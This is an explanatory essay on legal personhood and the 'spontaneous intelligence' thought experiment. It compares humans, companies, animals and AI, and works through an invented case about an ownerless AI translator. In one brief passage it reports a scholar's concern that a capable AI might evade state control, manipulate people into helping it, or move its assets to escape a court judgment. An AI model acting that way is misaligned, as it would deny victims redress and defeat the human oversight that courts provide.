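# Chen and Burgess on Spontaneous Intelligence and the Boundaries of Legal Personhood

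## What makes something a legal person

Legal personhood is the status that allows an entity to hold rights and bear duties in its own name. Humans and companies have this status, but chairs do not, and animals lack it almost everywhere. In *The boundaries of legal personhood*, Chen and Burgess (2019) test these divisions against spontaneous intelligence (SI), a hypothetical entity that arises within the internet without anyone having designed it. They examine how SI can "problematise differences between humans, artificial intelligence, companies and animals", in the words of their subtitle. The article appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (volume 27, issue 1, pages 73 to 92). Both are academic lawyers with doctorates from Edinburgh. Jiahong Chen works largely on data protection and cybersecurity law, according to the University of Sheffield's profile *Dr Jiahong Chen*. Paul Burgess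 teaches at Monash University in Australia and has written a book on AI and the rule of law, according to SMU's profile *Paul Burgess*.

The law recognises both natural persons, who are humans, and juristic persons, which are non-human entities such as companies that act through humans. Burgess and Chia Matallana, in *Artificial intelligences and legal persons as rule of law subjects*, observe that a company can claim the protection of the rule of law, whereas it would be odd to claim it for a chair. Being human has not always been enough to make someone a legal person. Roman law treated slaves as property, and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, recalls the English doctrine that husband and wife were one person, the husband.

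Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, distinguishes moral status, which means counting morally for one's own sake, from the way the law classifies an entity. A dog that feels pain may well have moral status even though the law treats it as a thing, while people do not generally think a shell company has moral status, although it is a legal person. Citizenship is different again because it ties someone to a particular state, whereas the Universal Declaration of Human Rights promises everyone recognition as a person before the law "everywhere". Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, in 2017, but Kurki finds the legal consequences extremely unclear and regards the episode as a marketing stunt. Nobody explained, for instance, what would happen if Sophia committed a crime or wanted to marry.

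### Humans, companies and animals

Natural personhood begins at birth and ends at death. A foetus is not a natural person, though Western legal systems let a child inherit from a father who died during the pregnancy if the child is later born alive. An infant is a natural person but can do almost nothing with that status. If a baby inherits a house that carries an annual tax, common-law countries usually put the house in trust for the child, while many civil-law countries make the child the owner and have a guardian manage it. Either way, an adult has to pay the tax. Kurki concludes that the duty belongs to the guardian, despite what law books say about the child's "capacity" for duties.

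Children gain the power to act by degrees, but they are equally legal persons at each stage. Kurki's example is Finland's law on religious freedom. The adults with custody decide the religious affiliation of a child under 12. From 12, nobody can change it without the child's written consent. From 15, the child can personally join or leave a religious community if the adults with custody agree. Once the child is an adult, nobody else has to agree.

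A company can own property, make contracts and sue, with people acting for it in each case. In the United States it also has some constitutional rights, under a doctrine dating from Supreme Court decisions of the 1880s. It cannot marry or be anyone's child, and EU data protection law gives it no data protection rights. Legal theorists have never agreed whether a company is shorthand for people who have agreed to act together, a creation of the state, or a real entity with interests of its own. Chesterman, who reviews all these theories, notes that in practice the state still decides what to recognize as a legal person.

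Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things. Kurki imagines a vet called Mary who sets up a one-woman company, Mary Inc., to keep her practice's assets separate from her own. She can now sign contracts under either name. The law has created a second set of rights and duties without creating a second being to hold them. A large organisation, by contrast, may be a group that acts in ways distinct from any of its members, in which case incorporation gives legal form to something that already existed. SI would likewise exist before any legislature or court took notice of it.

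The law mostly treats animals as property. Their owners can buy and sell them, and welfare laws forbid some mistreatment but usually don't give the animal standing in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has tried for more than a decade to change this through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court examines whether a detention is lawful. New York's courts rejected its petitions for the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko and the elephant Happy. In July 2026 Michigan's highest court declined to hear a case about seven chimpanzees, as Michigan Advance reported in *Michigan Supreme Court declines to hear habeas corpus case for chimpanzees* (2026).

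A case about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, was still before Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court in November, according to Angarone (2026), *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*. A former judge of New York's highest court supports the elephants in Fahey (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, and notes there that he wrote a concurring opinion in Tommy's case.

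In October 2026, a Pennsylvania appeal court decided whether elephants are legal persons without examining what elephants are like. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, a non-precedential ruling, refused a writ of habeas corpus for five elephants, stating that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ". Chattels are movable property. The court adopted the reasoning of the trial judge, Mary McGinley. Pennsylvania's habeas statute protects "any person" but doesn't define the term, so McGinley used the state's general definition, under which "person" includes corporations, partnerships, trusts, estates and natural persons. She then relied on dictionaries to read "natural person" as "human being", so the definition covers business trusts but excludes elephants. However, "includes" can introduce an incomplete list, so the conclusion depends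 heavily on the dictionaries and on the refusal of courts elsewhere to go beyond human beings.

### One right or a bundle of them

On the simplest view of legal personhood, an entity is a legal person if it holds, or can hold, even one right or duty. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor call this the singularist view in *AI as Legal Persons*. Kurki counts it as a version of what he calls the Orthodox View, which almost every jurist accepted in some form until recently.

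The consequences of the single-right view depend on what a right is. Under the will theory, a right-holder has legally enforceable control over someone else's duty, as a creditor can demand or waive a debt. Under the interest theory, it is enough that the duty serves the holder's interests, so a ban on beating dogs gives dogs a right. The single-right view then makes dogs persons, which most lawyers deny. These positions cannot all be correct, and Kurki gives up the single-right view. Switching to the will theory does not save it, because slaves in the antebellum United States could appeal criminal convictions, which is a right on either theory, and the law still classed them as property. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians, and it gives rights to bicycles too. Kurki reads such wording as drafting shorthand for "the same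 rules apply". Taken literally, it would make bicycles persons under the single-right view.

Some courts have required more of a legal person than holding a right. In Tommy's case in 2014, a New York court held that a legal person must be capable of duties as well as rights, and excluded chimpanzees because they cannot bear duties. Chesterman reports that critics replied that infants and comatose people have no such duties but are still persons. That objection seems to defeat the rule as the court stated it, though a court could still openly rely on species membership instead.

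Another variant, dominant in civil-law countries, defines a person as whoever has the capacity to hold rights. Kurki objects with the example of a woman who can own property and make contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. It would be strange to call her a legal person.

His alternative, the bundle theory, models personhood on ownership. An owner usually has several rights over a thing and can lack one of them and still be the owner. Similarly, a legal person holds many separable rights, duties and powers, which Kurki calls the incidents of personhood. The passive incidents, which even an infant can have, include protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. The active incidents, which require agency, are the power to manage one's own legal affairs and liability for what one does. The table below compares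 three bundles, using Kurki's incidents and, for family roles, a point that Novelli and colleagues make about companies.

| | Infant | Company | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life and body | Strong | Has no body to protect | Against some mistreatment |
| Owning property | Yes, under adult management | Yes | Generally no |
| Making contracts | Only through a representative | Yes, through its agents | No |
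| Suing | Only through a representative | Yes, through its agents | Generally no |
| Liability for wrongs | No | Yes | No |
| Family roles in law | Yes | No | No |

The infant's bundle consists mostly of protections and the company's mostly of powers and liabilities, yet nobody doubts that both are persons. Even the animal's column has exceptions, since some American states let an owner leave money in trust for a pet, which Kurki thinks arguably amounts to the pet owning property. Novelli and colleagues apply this comparison to AI. If the law treated an AI system like a child, the system would have protection from harm but no independent power to contract. If the law treated it like a company, it would have few protections but a general power to contract and sue. Asking whether an AI system should be a person therefore means little without specifying which bundle it would receive.

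Kurki admits that the bundle theory has fuzzy boundaries, since no particular number of incidents marks the point at which a right-holder becomes a person. A judge deciding a habeas petition may well prefer a yes-or-no test. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel proposes keeping the older view's simplicity by making personhood depend on holding fundamental rights. But the bundle theory has room for cases that the division into persons and things leaves out. In medieval England and Sweden, the community stripped outlaws of their rights, but nobody could own them, so they were neither persons nor property. An intelligence without an owner could start out in much the same position.

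### Reasons for granting personhood

Who ought to be a legal person is a separate question, and the reasons for granting the status fall into two groups. Inherent reasons concern the entity's own sake. If an animal can suffer, for example, that is a reason to give it rights against those who would hurt it. Instrumental reasons concern the interests of others. Companies are legal persons largely because separate personality lets a business outlast its founders and limits how much investors can lose, and these reasons apply whether or not the company itself deserves anything.

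Kurki expects the reason for granting personhood to shape the kind of personhood granted, and the two examples support him. The capacity to suffer is a reason to protect a being from harm but not to let it sign contracts, while commercial convenience can justify the power to contract without justifying protection from harm. An argument that an AI system should be liable for damages therefore needs more than the claim that it has feelings.

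Scholars dispute how far each kind of reason explains current law. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that legal personhood has historically served practical goals of governance and has not tracked moral agency. That fits companies and trusts very well. It fits the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of married women much less well, and Chesterman attributes those to moral and political struggle. Chesterman holds that neither kind of reason is yet sufficient for AI. He thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a person, but none has to, and for now all should refrain.

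Legal theorists disagree about whether the law can make anything a legal person. On what Kurki calls the Anything-Goes View, a legislature or court can do so just by deciding to. Kurki objects that a statute declaring a particular sip of coffee to be a person would be hard even to understand. He concludes that there must be some limit, and restricts legal personhood to entities for which things can go well or badly. In his view, these are mainly sentient beings and organised groups, and possibly AI systems. By that test, the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has legal personality by statute, is a doubtful case for anyone who does not share the Māori understanding of the river as a living whole.

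A good moral case for personhood may also fail in court. Judges apply existing law, and on the view that law and morality are separate, an entity can deserve personhood even if no judge has a duty to grant it.

### The article's place in the debate

Scholars had been arguing about AI and personhood for decades before 2019. According to Novelli and colleagues, legal writers of the early 1980s mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether a computer could be an author or who should pay when a robot causes harm. The foundational essay came in 1992, when the American legal theorist Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. During the 2000s, as machine learning spread, scholars turned to software that could make contracts, owe taxes or commit crimes. The latest period of interest began around 2017, when Sophia became a citizen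 and the European Parliament passed a resolution raising the idea of "electronic persons". Publications increased from 2018, and citations of Solum's essay roughly doubled.

Novelli and colleagues think the debate follows the technology, with optimism encouraging talk of whole bundles of rights and doubt narrowing the discussion to single rights. This pattern holds only loosely, because by their own account the surge of interest after 2017 came with growing pessimism about granting AI any broad form of personhood. Much of that pessimism was a reaction to concrete policy proposals.

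They place Chen and Burgess's article in this latest wave, among the theoretical contributions, as an example of work that uses AI in thought experiments about the boundaries of legal personhood. It does not appear in their chapter's separate section on proposals for legislation. The most similar work in their history is Solum's essay. Solum used the imagined trustee to find out what theories of personhood commit their holders to, and did not try to settle whether an AI should be a person. Chen and Burgess use SI for the same purpose, and they examine companies and animals as well as AI.

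## Spontaneous intelligence compared with humans, companies, animals and designed AI

Spontaneous intelligence (SI) arises within the internet without humans creating it. It acts autonomously and has no owner, designer or controller. It has no physical form, and it exists around the world without belonging to any particular jurisdiction. The following analysis applies ordinary legal rules to these features and does not summarize Chen and Burgess's argument.

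Most of these features are familiar on their own. Nobody owns a wild fox, nobody designed human beings, and a company has no body. SI is unusual because it has all of the features at once. Fiction offers a similar case in *Emergence*, an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which a starship's systems develop an intelligence that nobody on board planned. Burgess (2022) mentions the episode in passing in *The Rule of Law, Science Fiction and Fears of Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike SI, though, the ship has a captain and a location.

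### What each feature removes

Suppose SI moves money out of a pension fund, and the fund wants it back. If a designed AI had done this, the fund's lawyers could look for the firms that built, owned or ran it, and would often find too many candidates. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, describes production chains that are scattered across the world and prohibitively complex. She accuses European policymakers of wishful thinking for assuming that harm from AI ultimately traces back to existing people or companies, even if nobody can identify them. That assumption may be hard to use in court for designed AI, which at least has a maker somewhere, but SI has no maker or owner to find.

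The fund might still have someone to sue. If a hosting company noticed the transfers and did nothing, a court could perhaps hold it responsible for its own carelessness, but only if it had a legal duty to act.

SI would start without an owner, but it might not stay unowned. Property law usually favours whoever first takes possession of something that belongs to nobody. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case from 1805, one man was hunting a wild fox when another killed it and carried it off. The court held that chasing the fox had not made the hunter its owner. If courts extended the rule to SI, the first firm to confine it might claim it as property. To stay unowned, SI would therefore need a legal immunity from being owned, which is one of the incidents of personhood on the bundle theory.

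Spontaneous intelligence (SI) has no human creator, so we can't assume that someone made it for a purpose. The usual reason for giving companies legal personhood is that they serve human purposes. A product's purpose also helps courts judge whether it is defective. A self-driving car that ignores red lights is defective because its maker built it to drive safely. SI can't be defective in this sense, since nobody built it to do anything.

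Spontaneous intelligence (SI) may not count as artificial intelligence. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, defines an AI as a "human-built entity" that can act in ways characteristic of intelligent beings. This definition excludes SI. Burgess counts any machine that acts intelligently, including machines that do not exist yet, which could include SI. If a legislature copied Kurki's definition into a statute, its rules for AI systems would not cover SI, even if SI behaved exactly like a system they did cover.

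The claim that humans played no part in creating SI is also open to doubt, since people built the internet, wrote its software and filled it with their own words. Developers, for their part, don't specify everything a designed AI can do, because many of its abilities appear during training. The digital creatures in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, which Burgess and Chia Matallana examine as possible subjects of the rule of law, also develop in ways their makers don't foresee, but a company builds and sells them. Whether someone planned an entity's abilities is therefore a poor way to separate SI from designed AI. It is more useful to ask whether someone decided to build and release the entity, because that person or firm can answer for the decision.

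An autonomous entity does not act on anyone's instructions. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, and companies are bound by what their agents sign. In both cases a court can identify who gave the authority. Burgess describes three ways a state might hand lawmaking to AI, each with less human control than the last. AI might draft bills for people to vet and pass, add drugs to a banned list by itself under human supervision, or replace the legislators. Even then, somebody would have chosen to install the AI. Nobody would have authorised SI to do anything, so a court would have to treat its acts either as its own or like storm damage, for which nobody is to blame.

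Calling SI "autonomous" does not settle which of these is right. A fox is autonomous in the sense that no one directs it, yet the law doesn't blame foxes for killing hens. Before holding SI responsible, a court would also want to know whether it could understand and follow a rule. An entity could also act entirely on its own without being able to suffer or having any interests for the law to protect.

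SI has no physical form, so the law has no body to protect from injury or hold in a cell. Habeas corpus, which animal advocates have used for elephants and chimpanzees, concerns the custody of a body. Mocanu observes that some researchers think genuine intelligence requires a body, which is "lucky for robots" but excludes software. A legal test based on that view would reject SI regardless of what it could do.

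If SI is spread over thousands of machines, erasing it from one of them could be harmless or could destroy something essential. A court would struggle to tell which, and so whether the deletion was equivalent to killing. SI is also difficult to count. If a damaged cable cut it in two and both halves kept working, it would be unclear whether there were now two entities and which of them owed the pension fund its money. The law seldom faces this question about humans, who have separate bodies, or companies, which have entries in a register.

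Punishing SI would be harder still. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reports a common argument against giving robots legal personhood, that they might have "a body to kick, but no soul to damn". Robots also lack clear physical and financial boundaries, so it is unclear what a court could take from them. SI would not even have a body. Courts usually punish companies by taking their money, but SI starts with none. According to Mocanu, European policymakers came to see legal personality for AI as impractical mainly because an entity needs assets before it can pay damages. This requirement is circular for SI, because it could build up assets only if the law let it own property, which is itself a right that comes with personhood.

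The last feature is a court's authority over a defendant, which usually depends on some connection with the place, such as the defendant living there, having registered a company there, or the harm having happened there. SI has no home or registered office, but it can cause harm in a particular place. If the pension fund were in Manchester, the loss would give an English court a reason to hear the claim. The court would still need a defendant that the law recognises, a way to notify the defendant, and something to seize if the defendant lost.

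Existing law offers a partial solution. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, discuss in rem jurisdiction, which lets a court act against a thing instead of a person. It can provide relief when the defendant is unknown or out of reach, and it does not make the thing a legal person. Admiralty courts use it to arrest ships, and a court might similarly freeze an account that held the fund's money. This works only if an identifiable thing is within the court's reach. It would work much less well against SI as a whole, which would run on other people's machines in many countries.

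Courts in one country might also recognise SI as a person while courts in another order server operators to delete it. Companies largely avoid this problem because countries generally accept that a foreign company exists if its home state has registered it. SI has no home state whose decision other countries could accept. An international agreement could settle its status, but states would have to negotiate the agreement before they knew much about SI.

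### Where the analogies hold and break

The table compares SI with the entities whose boundaries it is meant to test. The entries are simplified, especially for animals and designed AI.

| | Human | Company | Animal | Designed AI | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None | Shareholders own its shares | Usually, unless wild | Usually | None |
| Made by humans for a purpose | No | Yes | Only through breeding | Yes | No |
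| Acts without human direction | Yes | No | Yes | To varying degrees | Yes |
| Body | Yes | No | Yes | Only if it is a robot | No |
| Legal home | Nationality or residence | Place of registration | Where it is kept or lives | Through its owner or operator | None |
| Who may have to pay for harm | The person | The company | The owner, if any | Maker, owner or operator | Nobody obvious |

SI resembles a human in having no owner or designer and in acting for itself. The likeness is limited, because the law treats people as persons without requiring them to show that they are autonomous. A newborn qualifies at once and has adults to act for it. SI would have no birth to register and no parent to speak for it. A court could appoint a guardian, but a guardian has to know what is good for the ward, and people would have little idea what SI needs, whereas they know roughly what a baby needs.

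Humans are also easier to control, and Burgess later cited the 2019 article for this point when discussing AIs that replace human legislators. Legal equality requires lawmakers to live under their own laws, and he objected that "non-human entities cannot be subject to the same controls as humans". He had earlier quoted the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, for whom the rule of law meant that everyone, whatever their rank, was "amenable to the jurisdiction of the ordinary tribunals". SI would clearly illustrate this difficulty, since a court could not imprison it or easily find it.

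That is a good reason to keep SI out of a legislature, but a weaker reason to deny it every kind of personhood, because companies are not subject to the same controls as humans. No court can imprison a company, so the law allows for fining it, dissolving it or prosecuting its directors instead. The difference in controls therefore supports giving SI a different set of rights and duties from a human's. It would justify giving SI none only if no substitute for those controls could work.

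The law can deal with a company even though it has no body and may operate in many countries, but it does so only through people. Someone files the registration documents, directors make the decisions, and the accounts show what a creditor can claim. If lawyers disagree about what a company has decided, they can read the minutes of its board meetings. SI has no directors, and if people registered a company on its behalf, those people would control the company. The corporate form could give SI a name and a bank account, but it would also give it human controllers, which the hypothetical assumes it doesn't have.

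Wild animals are a better match for SI's origins. Nobody designed or directs them, and if a wild boar runs into someone's car, there may be nobody to sue. This is tolerable because such harm is limited and people can fence animals out, capture them or shoot them. If an intelligence could empty bank accounts in several countries at once, it would be much harder to justify leaving victims to bear their own losses.

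Courts have sometimes refused to treat animals as persons because animals cannot bear duties. That reason would not apply in the same way to SI, which might understand a contract and offer to perform it. But a court that relied on the dictionary meaning of "natural person", as the Pennsylvania court did for the elephants, could still exclude SI because it is not a human being.

Mocanu warns that analogies with animals and companies wrongly suggest a single ranking of entities by their similarity to humans, with more rights for those nearer the top. The table supports her because it shows similarities and differences that a single scale can't capture. SI is closer to a human than a company is in ownership and autonomy, but it lacks the body that humans and animals have. A legislature using the analogies would do better to take them one at a time, for instance by borrowing from company law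 on assets and from guardianship law on representation.

Designed AI is the most revealing comparison because it could match SI in everything except its history. A system built by a firm and one that arose by itself could have the same abilities and, if they have any, the same feelings. Since neither would be more intelligent or suffer more, a law that protects only the second has to be justified by its effects on other people. For example, the firm has invested in its product, and victims can already sue the firm. These are instrumental reasons, and they may be good ones. Making the firm pay for its system's mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them, but SI has no equivalent firm to influence.

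But the comparison also makes it harder to apply some inherent arguments to only one of the two. Anyone who thinks SI deserves protection because it can suffer must also accept that a designed system deserves protection if it can suffer. The firm's ownership of the system might explain why protecting it is costly, but would not make its suffering less real.

The entity's history could still matter to its own claim in one way. A firm can train a system to claim or deny that it has feelings, and may profit from either answer. Nobody would have trained SI to give a commercially useful answer, so there would be one less reason to distrust its statements. They could be unreliable even so, because SI would have arisen in a network full of human writing about pain, love and the fear of death, and might simply reproduce what people write.

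### How SI differs from earlier thought experiments

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) bases both of his scenarios on roles and rights that already exist in law. In one, an AI serves as a trustee, managing property for the benefit of others. In the other, an AI claims constitutional rights. Solum used the legal setting, which he called a "pragmatic Occam's razor", to see which philosophical arguments about artificial intelligence would make a practical difference.

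In Alan Turing's test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. John Searle replied with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. By matching the shapes of the characters, this person sends out replies that convince readers outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a program could likewise produce the right answers without understanding anything. Solum asks what practical difference the missing understanding would make. One can ask, for instance, whether beneficiaries would be any worse off if an AI trustee managed their money well without understanding it in Searle's sense.

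Searle argues that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. His argument applies equally to SI, even though his rule book has an author and SI does not, because it does not depend on anyone having written the rules. So the hypothetical does not help resolve the dispute about machine minds.

The legal setting is different for SI. A trustee has a document that sets out its job, beneficiaries who can complain and a court that can replace it. An AI trustee would enter the law through a human decision to appoint it, and much of the argument would be about whether it could do the work. Nobody appoints SI, so its competence at a particular job would not explain why the law should deal with it at all. The constitutional scenario is closer because the AI asks for something for itself. But the AI makes that claim under one country's constitution, while SI would first have to show why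 that constitution applied to it.

Solum also favors using legal cases because the law contains practical judgments that people have tested over a long time. A new case has to fit with old ones, and this can expose a view that looks attractive only in isolation. The method has fewer close precedents to draw on when the new case is as strange as SI. The legal rules about wild foxes, arrested ships and company registers each help with part of it, but they were made to solve different problems. Solum also cautions against moving too quickly from a legal conclusion to a moral one, since a morally wrong law can last for a very long time.

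In his 2011 article *Do Androids Dream?*, the American legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard considered a computer system that asks to be a person rather than someone's property. He argued that it should have the right to own itself if it was capable of complex thought and communication, had a sense of itself and a plan for its life, and could live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

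The owner of a designed AI may have spent a fortune building it, and can oppose its freedom by arguing that people are entitled to what they make. A familiar reply is that parents make children without owning them, but a court would still have to decide whether to compensate the owner. If SI met Hubbard's conditions, this dispute would not arise, because no maker would lose an investment. Any remaining objections would have to concern SI itself or the effect of its freedom on everyone else.

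The condition about living in a community would probably be the hardest for SI to meet. Mutual self-interest requires each side to have something the other wants. People could offer SI electricity and working networks, and threaten to withdraw them if it broke its promises. But doing so would mean switching off systems they also depend on, so SI might reasonably doubt the threat.

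## Whether an intelligence without an owner should be a legal person

An invented dispute makes the question easier to judge. An SI translates technical manuals online and has earned £80,000, which a payment company holds in an account under a made-up name. The SI agrees to translate some safety manuals for a machinery importer in Leeds, then stops halfway because another customer offers more. The importer misses a delivery date and loses £50,000. The importer also owes the SI £5,000 for an earlier job. The companies whose servers the SI runs on have discovered it and plan to delete every copy.

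Under ordinary rules, the importer would struggle even to call its loss a breach of contract, because a contract needs two parties that are legal persons. If the SI is a thing, there was no contract to break. The SI also has no maker or owner to sue, so the importer is in much the same position as a business that lost £50,000 to a flood.

The obvious target is the £80,000, perhaps through an in rem action like those against ships. American courts have heard such actions against 422 casks of wine, in 1828, and packets of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", in 1941. Alexander and colleagues read these cases as deciding only who may have the goods. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that maritime law personifies the vessel to create a defendant that courts can always sanction, and that legislatures could do the same for AI systems that outlive their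 creators.

The first reading describes existing law more convincingly, because arresting a ship works largely by pressing its owner to come forward and pay, and nobody will come forward for the SI. A court could still freeze the account, but without a contract the importer has no obvious claim to the money. A thing also cannot own money, so the British state might argue that the £80,000 is ownerless and belongs to the Crown.

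Deletion looks simpler, because the hosting companies are only clearing unwanted software off their own machines. Deleting the SI would inconvenience its customers. Whether it would also wrong the SI depends on whether the SI has interests of its own, which the story so far doesn't establish.

### The ability to bear duties

One argument against personhood is based on duties. In a 2017 article on robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees, the legal scholar S. M. Solaiman wrote that a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights, and must be subject to the sanctions that the law ordinarily applies to humans. The SI may know its rights, but no court can imprison it, so it fails the test and cannot be a person.

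The objection critics raised in Tommy's case applies here too, since infants would also fail the test. Sebo's *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* distinguishes legal agents, who can have duties, from legal patients, who can have rights, and everyone starts life only as a patient.

A defender of the duties test can reply that perhaps only those who can bear duties should have the power to take them on, for instance by signing contracts. Infants are not a counterexample to this narrower rule, because they cannot make contracts for themselves. But the rule only helps decide whether the importer could hold the SI to a contract, not whether the SI may be deleted.

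The SI might well pass the narrower test. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki argues that an AI can make a legal contract without any inner experience of understanding it, as long as its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing. Breaking a contract does not show that an AI cannot make one. Kurki describes a small hotel that has promised a room to a family of four when a family of twelve asks to book the whole building. The owner moves the smaller family across the road at a 30 per cent discount, and everyone is better off, although the hotel has breached its contract. The SI also dropped one customer for a better offer, but did nothing to make up the customer's loss.

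Kurki suggests that courts could punish an AI by disabling it. This could deter even an AI that has no fear of death, since a disabled AI cannot pursue its goals. In the invented case, though, the hosting companies intend to delete the SI whatever it does, so the threat of being disabled gives it no reason to pay the importer.

### Responsibility when nobody is behind the machine

Another argument against personhood is that people who build and release AI systems for their own benefit should pay when those systems cause harm. If the machine were a legal person, they could send their victims to it instead, and it might have no money. The law should therefore keep the humans responsible. Chesterman gives the example of a manufacturer telling the victim of a driverless car to collect damages from the car, which is "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. He would rather make code traceable,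 impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm.

The opening premise is false for the SI because nobody built or released it. Refusing to let the importer sue it therefore does not keep a careless developer liable. The argument has to be about incentives instead. If the law made ownerless AI systems persons, people would have a reason to make theirs ownerless.

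People may already have a way to make an AI a legal person. Kurki discusses a scheme by the American scholar Shawn Bayern, in which someone founds a limited liability company, signs an agreement that puts an AI in charge of all its decisions, and then withdraws. Under a model American statute, such a company can exist without members for up to ninety days, and Bayern argues that founders can waive the limit. Kurki doesn't assess whether Bayern is right about the law, but agrees that the AI would become a legal person if the scheme worked. He imagines an unpopular property tycoon who uses it to launch "AI Inc." to promote business in a district where he owns land. The tycoon no longer controls the company, but he still gains if land prices rise.

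The translator in the invented case might likewise be a program that some firm built and then disowned. A court would struggle to rule this out, because a firm trying to escape liability would take care to leave no trace.

One answer is that making the machine liable need not release the humans from liability. Kurki points out that programmers and owners can still be responsible if they intentionally create an AI that commits crimes. A legislature could let the importer sue the SI and also require any maker identified later to pay whatever the SI could not. That would weaken the incentive to disown AI systems if investigators found makers often enough to worry firms.

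*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and excludes ownerless systems. An AI agent that acts on its own behalf cannot join its proposed registry. An agent that loses its human principal also loses its authority, at the latest when its credentials expire, and every system in the scheme then rejects it. The payment company would have turned the SI away, and the importer would have had a warning. The scheme is probably better at preventing such losses than at compensating for them, since it offers nothing to a victim who dealt with the SI outside it. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person.

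### Sentience and uncertainty

The case for protecting the SI from deletion rests on its own interests. People can owe duties to any being that matters for its own sake, and the law should protect such beings from serious harm. A being that can suffer matters in this way, so if the SI can suffer, the law should protect it. Kurki says that such an AI would have "ultimate value" and could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant or someone in a coma.

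A few protections would not make the SI a person. Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that bans cruelty to household robots, which would give them rights but leave them as property. They would probably be persons if nobody could own them and the law treated attempts to shut them down as attempted homicide. Under such a law, the hosting companies' plan to shut down the SI would count as planning a homicide.

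The argument is weakest on whether the SI can suffer. Translating manuals and holding out for a better price are signs of intelligence, which is different from being able to feel pain. Chesterman warns against mistaking "eloquence for experience" and finds no evidence of consciousness in any AI system so far.

Sebo replies that the law should not wait for proof. Driving drunk is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in a thousand, and he thinks an equally small chance that a being matters is enough to give its interests some weight. To show how easily AI systems could meet that threshold, he uses numbers that he considers too sceptical. He allows a one-in-four chance that only humans can be persons. Three rival views base personhood on social contracts, on membership of a community, or on capacities such as sentience. Each has a strict and a lenient version, and he gives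 each of the six versions a one-in-eight chance of being right. He then supposes that AI systems can qualify only under the lenient versions, with a one-in-eight chance under each. The total chance that they qualify is 3 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 3/64, which is roughly one in twenty.

These inputs are stipulated, so the result doesn't estimate anything about a particular AI, but it does show how confident a sceptic has to be. A sceptic who accepted the other numbers would need to put the chance of qualifying under each lenient version below 1 in 375 to bring the total under one in a thousand. Someone who is sure that software cannot feel, and that nothing else about it could matter, may be willing to do that. Others will find it difficult, especially because Sebo allows that having goals of one's own might be enough to matter, and the SI plainly acts as if it has goals.

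How much weight the SI's interests should get is a further question. On one version of the precautionary principle that Sebo describes, people who are unsure whether an action would cause harm should assume that it would. The hosting companies would then have to treat deletion much like killing. On an expected-value approach, they would multiply the seriousness of the harm by its probability and weigh the result against the cost of keeping the SI running. They may be able to avoid deletion at little expense by stopping the SI and storing a copy. That would satisfy most people who are unsure, if the copy preserves whatever matters about the SI.

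Sebo also considers the objection that rights for vast numbers of insects and AI systems would overwhelm the courts. He suggests that a judge could hear the claims of billions of chatbots together, in "the ultimate class action lawsuit". He adds that courts already fail many humans, and nobody concludes that those humans are not persons. A single SI would hardly strain the courts, but the objection would become serious if it could copy itself and each copy had the same rights.

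### Usefulness and enforcement

The most direct argument for personhood is that legislatures may create legal persons when this serves people's interests, regardless of the SI's feelings. The SI's customers would benefit from dealing with something that can own money and be liable for its debts, so a legislature should make it a person for those purposes. The importer would then have a contract with the SI and could sue it for breach. The SI would have £80,000 to pay damages from, and the importer could recover £45,000 after subtracting the £5,000 the importer owes.

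Chesterman objects that liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience, and a sufficiently capable AI might evade the state's control or manipulate people into helping it. An SI that expected to lose in court could move its money before the hearing. The importer might then be worse off than if the law had never recognised the SI, since it might have signed the contract only because it expected to be able to sue.

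However, enforcement can bypass the SI, because a judge can order the payment company to freeze the SI's account. The law could also require the SI to leave a deposit before it trades, which resembles the financial security that Chesterman recommends. These measures would fail if the SI kept its earnings in a cryptocurrency that no company controlled. The case for letting it trade as a person therefore depends heavily on where it keeps its money.

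Some alternatives to personhood do not fit the SI. Chesterman suggests that AI systems could act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, but the SI has no human to act for. States could also reserve personhood for humans and their institutions. Idaho and Utah have already barred it for AI, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). A ban would settle the SI's status but would not make up the importer's £50,000 loss.

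### Granting part of the bundle

Under the bundle theory, a legislature could accept some of these arguments and reject others. Kurki separates an AI's ultimate value from its responsibility and its role in commerce, because each involves different incidents of personhood. The table shows what some possible bundles would mean for the invented case.

| The SI's status | Importer's claim for £50,000 | SI's claim for £5,000 | Does deletion legally wrong the SI? |
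|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | No contract to enforce | None | No |
| Commercial powers only | Against the SI and its money | Yes | Not for its own sake |
| Protection only | No contract to enforce | None | Yes |
| Both | Against the SI and its money | Yes | Yes |

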